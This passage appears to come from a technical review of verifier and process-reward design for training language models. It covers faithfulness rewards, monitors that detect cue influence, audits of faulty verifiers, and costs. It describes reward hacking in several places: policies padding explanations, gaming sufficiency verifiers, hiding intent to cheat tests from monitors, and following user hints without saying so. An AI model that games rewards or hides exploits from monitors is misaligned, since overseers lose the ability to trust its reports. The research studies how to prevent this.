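One remedy scores each sentence of the reasoning with a small model that detects unsupported claims. If the final answer is right, a supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one −1. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. The method also cuts off a rollout at its first unsupported sentence and samples a new continuation from there, so that training can compare the bad continuation with an alternative from the same starting point.

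Among responses with right answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This was measured with a different model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to produce what the PRM rewards. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 turn false statements from the original model's reasoning into new questions. The trained model gave supported answers to 65.5% of these, compared with 52.9% after ordinary GRPO and 40.5% before training. The improvement therefore extended beyond the wording of the reasoning to the answers.

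The sentence scores may not account for most of the improvement, however. Without the resampling, the share of supported answers over five datasets fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's 66.2%. The policy also exploited the scores by writing correct sentences that added nothing, a familiar form of reward hacking, so Nie and colleagues had to penalise redundancy and repetition.

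### FaithRL and support from evidence

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim with *FaithRL*, a different method from the one of the same name by Nie and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several documents. For some questions, a necessary document is missing and the right response is "I don't know".

The outcome reward depends on the untrained model's record. If it answers a share x of the questions correctly and a share y wrongly, the rewards are

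- +y for a correct answer or a justified refusal
- 0 for an unnecessary refusal
- −x for a wrong answer

On the MuSiQue question set, Qwen2.5-7B started with x = 0.592 and y = 0.163, so a correct answer earned 0.163 and a wrong one lost 0.592. If a refusal earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right has a positive expected reward only when p × 0.163 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.592, which requires p to be above 78%. The reward therefore favors refusing when the model would otherwise guess.

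A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then checks whether the required evidence supports each step. In rollouts with a positive advantage, only supported steps receive the update, so unsupported steps are neither reinforced nor penalized. In all other rollouts, only unsupported steps receive the update. The same rule worked best for the step verdicts in ScalePRM.

During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average results on three question sets, with justified refusals counted as correct.

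| Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| The new outcome reward alone | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| The step filter alone | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new outcome reward. The step filter mainly recovered the correct answers lost under that reward. In one published example, the documents did not give the location of an uprising. The GRPO policy answered "Haiti", while the FaithRL policy noted that the documents named no specific place and declined to answer.

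These results are less relevant to private reasoning than the word "faithful" suggests. The policies wrote numbered steps in their visible output, so the verifier scored a solution, not private reasoning. It checked whether the evidence supported a step, not whether the step influenced the answer. A model could pick an answer because the user hinted at it and then cite documents that support it, and every step would pass. The method also requires developers to know which evidence each question needs, which they don't know for most training tasks.

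### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tie the reward to the model's behaviour. Their main experiments insert a cue into a question with two possible answers, for example a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The method then goes as follows:

1. The model answers the question both with and without the cue.
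2. A second model, the simulator, sees the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts the model's answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful version more likely and the original unfaithful version less likely.

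The simulator needs the reasoning to disclose when the cue changed the answer, and would be misled if the model falsely claimed that the cue had mattered. The reward does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, the model judged whether it was wrong for someone to eat her husband's doughnut, after the user had suggested that it was not. Before training, the model presented the answer "no" in its reasoning as a moral judgment. After training, it argued for "yes" and then stated that it would adjust the answer to agree with the user. The final answer was still "no", but a monitor could now see why the model gave it.

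Hase and Potts measure how well a monitor detects the influence of cues with

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that detects half of the cases with no false alarms scores 0.71, or 71 points. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Training beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and the best reasoning-effort setting by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b.

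The rewriting step also sped up training, which reached in two hours a score that took reinforcement learning alone more than ten hours. On kinds of cue absent from training, the scores were 81 with rewriting and about 67 without it. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged.

The method generalised unevenly. For cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53 to 57. When a model generated varied follow-up questions instead of inserting cues, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Task accuracy usually fell by a point or two. Hase and Potts did not combine the method with a reward for correct answers, so we don't know whether the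 disclosures would last if a faulty verifier also rewarded shortcuts.

### Rewarding good steps and penalising bad ones

Under GRPO, rewarding reasoning without a shortcut is equivalent to penalizing reasoning with one. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and −1. The safety of either scheme depends on whether the policy gains by leaving something out of its reasoning.

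A PRM meant to reward sound reasoning can also reward a model for hiding its intent to exploit the tests. Suppose its private reasoning contains four sound steps that score 0.9 and one sentence about exploiting the tests that scores 0.1. Deleting that sentence raises the average from 0.74 to 0.9 and the minimum from 0.1 to 0.9, even if the final program still exploits them. Counterfactual simulation training penalizes such omissions because they make the simulator's prediction fail. However, the developer has to know of a possible influence to remove it and observe the difference, and the most damaging exploits in RLVR are often ones nobody anticipated.

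The Countdown-Code task would suit a direct test, because cheating is easy to identify there. Researchers could start from one reasoning model that sometimes cheats and train copies with the same faulty test plus one of the following:

- no further reward
- a PRM reward for sound steps in the private reasoning
- a penalty for mentioning cheating there
- a reward for reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's behaviour
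- a PRM reward for the visible solution only

Researchers would keep the average size of the extra rewards equal and would need to run each version several times. They would use a monitor that is not used in training to record how often each policy cheats and how many of its cheats it discloses in its reasoning. They should also include a way to cheat that the simulator reward never covers.

If the PRM for private reasoning lowered disclosure as much as the explicit penalty did, without reducing cheating, Google's policy should also cover rewards for good reasoning. If it reduced cheating without lowering disclosure, the case for scoring private reasoning would be much stronger. The version that scores only the visible solution matters because the same parameters produce the solution and the private reasoning, so rewarding only the solution could still change the private reasoning.

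## Matching the remedy to the failure

Before training, developers can learn a lot about how a verifier fails by testing it on responses of known quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such a test predicts the results of training. It uses a task where a program can compute the true quality of every response, including its reasons.

### A task with exactly known reasons

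The task uses access-control policies, which are rule sets that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each rule set uses ten facts about a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the kind of data involved. The language model in training receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can apply the rules to all of them and work out which facts determine a decision.

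Suppose a rule set blocks any request in which a user who has not logged in tries to send passwords. These two facts form a *minimal sufficient reason*. Together they settle the decision whatever the other eight facts are, and neither does so alone. The true reward of an explanation combines two quantities:

- *Precision* is the share of the cited facts that belong to some minimal sufficient reason.
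- *Recall* is the share of the facts in a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites. If there are several such reasons, the best match counts.

The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In one published example, the model cited eight facts, only three of which mattered. Precision was 0.375 and recall was 1, so the true reward was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55.

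Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of faulty verifier:

- *Outcome-only* checks only that the explanation states the right decision.
- *Sufficiency* checks how far the cited facts settle the decision.
- *Recall-only* ignores precision.
- *Extraction noise* randomly misreads which facts the explanation cites.
- *Coarse categories* treats related facts as the same.
- *Outdated rules* lacks one of the rules.
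- *Judge model* uses Claude Haiku instead of a program to list the cited facts.

The sufficiency verifier gave the explanation with eight facts a perfect score, because irrelevant facts never make a sufficient set insufficient.

### Selection error and the four training patterns

Before training, the researchers ran the verifiers on prepared explanations for 60 requests. Some explanations were accurate, some cited every fact, and some cited only irrelevant ones. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half an error. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208. The researchers also measured each verifier's average bias, calling a verifier optimistic if its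 scores were above the true reward on average and pessimistic if they were below it.

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps. Before training, the model's true reward on unfamiliar rule sets was 0.731. The selection errors and biases in the table come from a second audit, which used rule sets like those in training and also covered the judge model. Where the table gives two values for the true reward, they come from two runs.

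| Verifier | Selection error | Average bias | True reward after training | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | – |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Starved |
| Noise, 5% per fact | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Diluted |
| Noise, 15% per fact | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
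| Noise, 30% per fact | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Harmless |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Judge model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Harmless |

In the hacked runs, the model learned to cite more facts. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on unfamiliar rule sets ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a length monitor would not have detected the change.

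The outcome-only run was *starved* of signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, and 137 of the 150 steps had a silent group.

Noise weakened the signal. It did more damage here than in experiments that reversed whole verdicts, because misreading each of ten facts 15% of the time leaves at least one error in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10).

The harmless verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking. The researchers had expected the model to hack the judge, whose scores averaged 0.884 at the start, when the true reward was 0.731. But the audit found few ranking errors, and the run ended close to the 0.871 average achieved with the exact reward. In this one run, a judge that passed the audit did no measurable harm.

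Selection error alone would not have predicted these patterns. It was about the same for the sufficiency verifier and for 15% noise, and only the bias separates them. The researchers combined the measurements in a formula:

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps without a silent group

The best-fitting β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. But the researchers had fitted the formula to these same runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the formula predicted a loss of 0.31 for the sufficiency verifier, but the actual loss was 0.08.

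In all ten such repetitions, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. The audit therefore seems to predict the kind of damage much better than the amount.

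The evidence also comes from one family of tasks and from models with at most 4 billion parameters. The audit gave similar results on 14 public rule sets, but the task was too easy for training to show any clear damage. The audit exposed padding only because the researchers had included padded explanations among the test texts. Other developers would have to think of the exploit themselves or find it in their model's outputs.

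### Auditing a verifier

An audit should start with outputs from the policy the developer plans to train. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding the word "python" ruined a base model but did not harm an instruction-tuned one, which never wrote the word. They sampled 16 responses to each of 576 questions to find which phrases their policy used.

To measure both of a verifier's error rates, people or a trusted check should label some of the responses it accepts and some it rejects. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and reviewers read 100 from each group. They find 10 wrong answers among the accepted responses and 20 right ones among the rejected. Across all 1,000 responses, this suggests the verifier accepts about 30 of 590 wrong answers and rejects about 140 of 410 right ones. The false-positive rate is then about 5%, the false-negative rate about 34%, and J about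 0.61. Small samples can miss rare errors. If reviewers find no false positives among 300 wrong answers, the true rate could still be about 1%.

The trusted check can also be wrong, so it needs testing too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared the original tests for a set of Python problems with a much larger set of extra tests. In one series of training runs, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, but only 48% of those programs were actually wrong. Rejecting a bad response also should not count as a success if the verifier could not parse it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), one tool accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it could not parse any of them.

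Silent groups that the verifier accepts completely need a separate count from those it rejects completely, and reviewers should read some of each. Right answers in a rejected group point to a faulty verifier, and bad reasoning in an accepted group means that the verifier misses something the developer cares about.

To look for triggers, developers can take any feature that several false positives share, such as a stock opening or an empty answer, and compare how often the verifier accepts wrong answers with and without it. If the rates are 60% and 3%, the feature is probably a trigger. Developers can then measure its frequency and conditional advantage, which together largely determined the damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Of the 148 common phrases they examined, 119 had a negative conditional advantage.

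Sampling can miss a trigger that the policy rarely produces. Ray therefore generates deliberately bad responses and runs them through both the verifier and a stricter version of it. Responses that only the original verifier accepts show what to fix. In a test with a deliberately faulty code checker, accepting returned values but not printed text cut the false-positive rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest. But on one set of mathematical answers, a stricter checker that eliminated all 10 false positives could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for the original.

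The following table gives a reasonable first remedy for each result:

| Audit result | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Errors without a pattern, and J well above zero | Keep the verifier and allow for slower training |
| Many right answers rejected | Repair the checker or recheck its rejections |
| A trigger that the policy already produces | Fix the verifier before training |
| Whole groups that really are wrong | Sample guided attempts, or use step scores for those groups only |
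| Right results with wrong reasoning | Use step-level feedback that passes its own audit |
| No affordable check, and hardly any successes | Fine-tune on curated demonstrations |

Developers need to test any repair on the responses that exposed the fault. The first version of Rajan's audit reported repairing 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, a result that Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats. That count relied on a judge model. When Rajan ran the new tests against the exploits, the tests had repaired only 2 of the 8 tasks that were truly exploitable. A later version of the procedure, which ran every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

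An audit before training will still miss some faults. During the *Avalon-M1* run, for example, the developers found that one public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of trusted checks during training. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass by cheating and the other six fail. If a trusted check lowers the two rewards from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it lowers them to −1, the policy learns to avoid the cheat.

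### Auditing a PRM

A candidate PRM needs the same tests. Developers can measure its selection error on pairs of solutions of known quality, combining step scores by the rule they plan to use in training. The pairs should include padded, unfinished and empty solutions, since policies have learned to exploit all three. Developers should measure false positives and false negatives separately because, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, false positives do more harm.

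*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs by adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, and inserting words such as "clearly", none of which changes whether a solution is correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, redundant steps raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions by more than 10%. Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to reordering, which cut the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. This loss of correlation is more worrying than the higher scores because it can change how solutions rank.

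A PRM can withstand harmless edits and still fail in training, as Tiwari and colleagues found with the Qwen PRM. A short trial run, checked against a separate measure of quality, is therefore a sensible last step.

### Science answers rejected for their format

A developer who trains a policy on physics and chemistry problems may find that the checker rejects most of the right answers. *StudyBench* (2026) reports such a case. Its rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B to olympiad-style questions, and a judge model then accepted 1,753 of the rejected answers. If all of the judge's verdicts were right and the checker never accepted a wrong answer, the checker accepted only 29.7% of the right answers. Many of the right answers it rejected used a different notation or differed slightly in a numerical value.

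On these figures, 37% of the answers were right, but the checker rewarded only 11% of all answers. If every question were equally hard, 39% of groups of eight answers would get no reward, compared with about 2% under a perfect checker.

The developer should repair the checker, because a PRM would add a second fallible judge to solutions that are already right. Equivalent rewrites of the reference answers, like Xin's, provide test cases without human labels. A judge model can then recheck the remaining rejections. If it wrongly rejects 16% of right answers, J would rise as long as it accepted fewer than 59% of wrong ones. This limit is generous, but it assumes random errors, so the developer still has to look for inputs that trigger false acceptances. *StudyBench* avoids this risk by using only the rule-based checker as a training reward and keeping the judge for evaluation.

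Leaving the checker unchanged might only delay training, because a policy can learn to use the formats the checker accepts. But the policy can adapt in unwanted ways. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. And if the checker rejects every answer in some field, the policy can't learn that field at all.

### Explanations that must be right for the right reasons

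A company might want an assistant to explain why its security system blocked a request. As the starved run showed, an outcome verifier that checks only the decision is no use for this, so the company needs feedback on the reasons.

If the rules are executable, a program can compute the true reasons, so no PRM is necessary. In most fields, such as medicine, experts would have to rank pairs of explanations, and the developer would check a PRM's or judge's choices against their rankings. With 200 pairs and a measured selection error of 0.09, the true value probably lies between 0.05 and 0.13. No study has established a safe limit for this error. In the access-control experiments, verifiers with selection errors up to 0.09 did little or no harm, while optimistic verifiers with errors near 0.2 led to reward hacking.

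A PRM that rewards padding needs a precision term, which lowers an explanation's score when it includes irrelevant reasons. If the PRM still fails the audit, the company can fine-tune on explanations that experts have checked. The final evaluation should also report precision separately, because a combined score can hide padding. On public rule sets not used in its training, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier had the highest combined score of six models, 0.779, because it cited nearly every fact.

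### A task the model almost never solves

Suppose a policy designs laboratory procedures, about 1% of them work, and testing one takes a week. Even if testing were instant and perfectly accurate, 92% of groups of eight would contain no working procedure and so provide no training signal. If the developer replaces the test with a judge that accepts every working procedure and 5% of the others, 83% of the rewarded procedures will be failures.

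A PRM is also hard to obtain here. Monte Carlo step labels would require thousands of laboratory tests, and the developer has too few successes to properly audit a PRM trained on a judge model's labels. But experts can collect procedures that have already worked and write out the reasoning behind them, so curated SFT is the best first step. The evidence for this is indirect. In the weak-supervision study by Rahman and colleagues, SFT on reasoning traces prepared a small Llama model for reinforcement learning, but only on mathematics.

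The SFT demonstrations need variety. In one experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on explanations written from a template, and it then gave the same response to a prompt every time, so no group provided a training signal. After SFT, the developer should check that repeated responses differ and then repeat the verifier audit, because SFT can change how much the verifier harms performance. When a longer round of SFT made Phi-3.5-mini better at the access-control task, the drop in performance from training with the sufficiency verifier grew from 0.02, which is within the noise, to 0.09.

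### What the remedies cost

Labelling costs vary enormously by task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per model label for hate speech in short comments. For hard proofs, the experts behind Hard2Verify spent more than 500 hours checking 1,860 steps, or at least 16 minutes per step. At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour, each label would cost about $13. Checking a ten-step solution would take about 2.7 hours, and writing a good demonstration could take less time.

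Automatic step labels are much cheaper, but the number of tokens they take depends on the method. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives averages of 8.8 steps per solution and 625 tokens per full continuation. With eight continuations per step, averaging about half that length, Monte Carlo labels take about 22,000 tokens per solution, while one critique by a judge model takes about 1,900.

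Scoring rollouts during training can add little overhead or a great deal. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels the steps of failed episodes with a language model. Each training step took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for a method without such labels, though both ran on shared machines. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that for a judge that searches the web, the search fees alone would be $344,064 over 300 training steps, compared with about $3,818 in computing costs for its own reward pipeline.

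An audit usually takes little time or money compared with repairs. Reading 200 responses would take about 17 hours if each takes five minutes, and Rajan's audit of 400 rewarded coding rollouts cost $2.51. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 programming tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the revised benchmark and found exploits in 23, so a developer should budget for more than one round of repairs.
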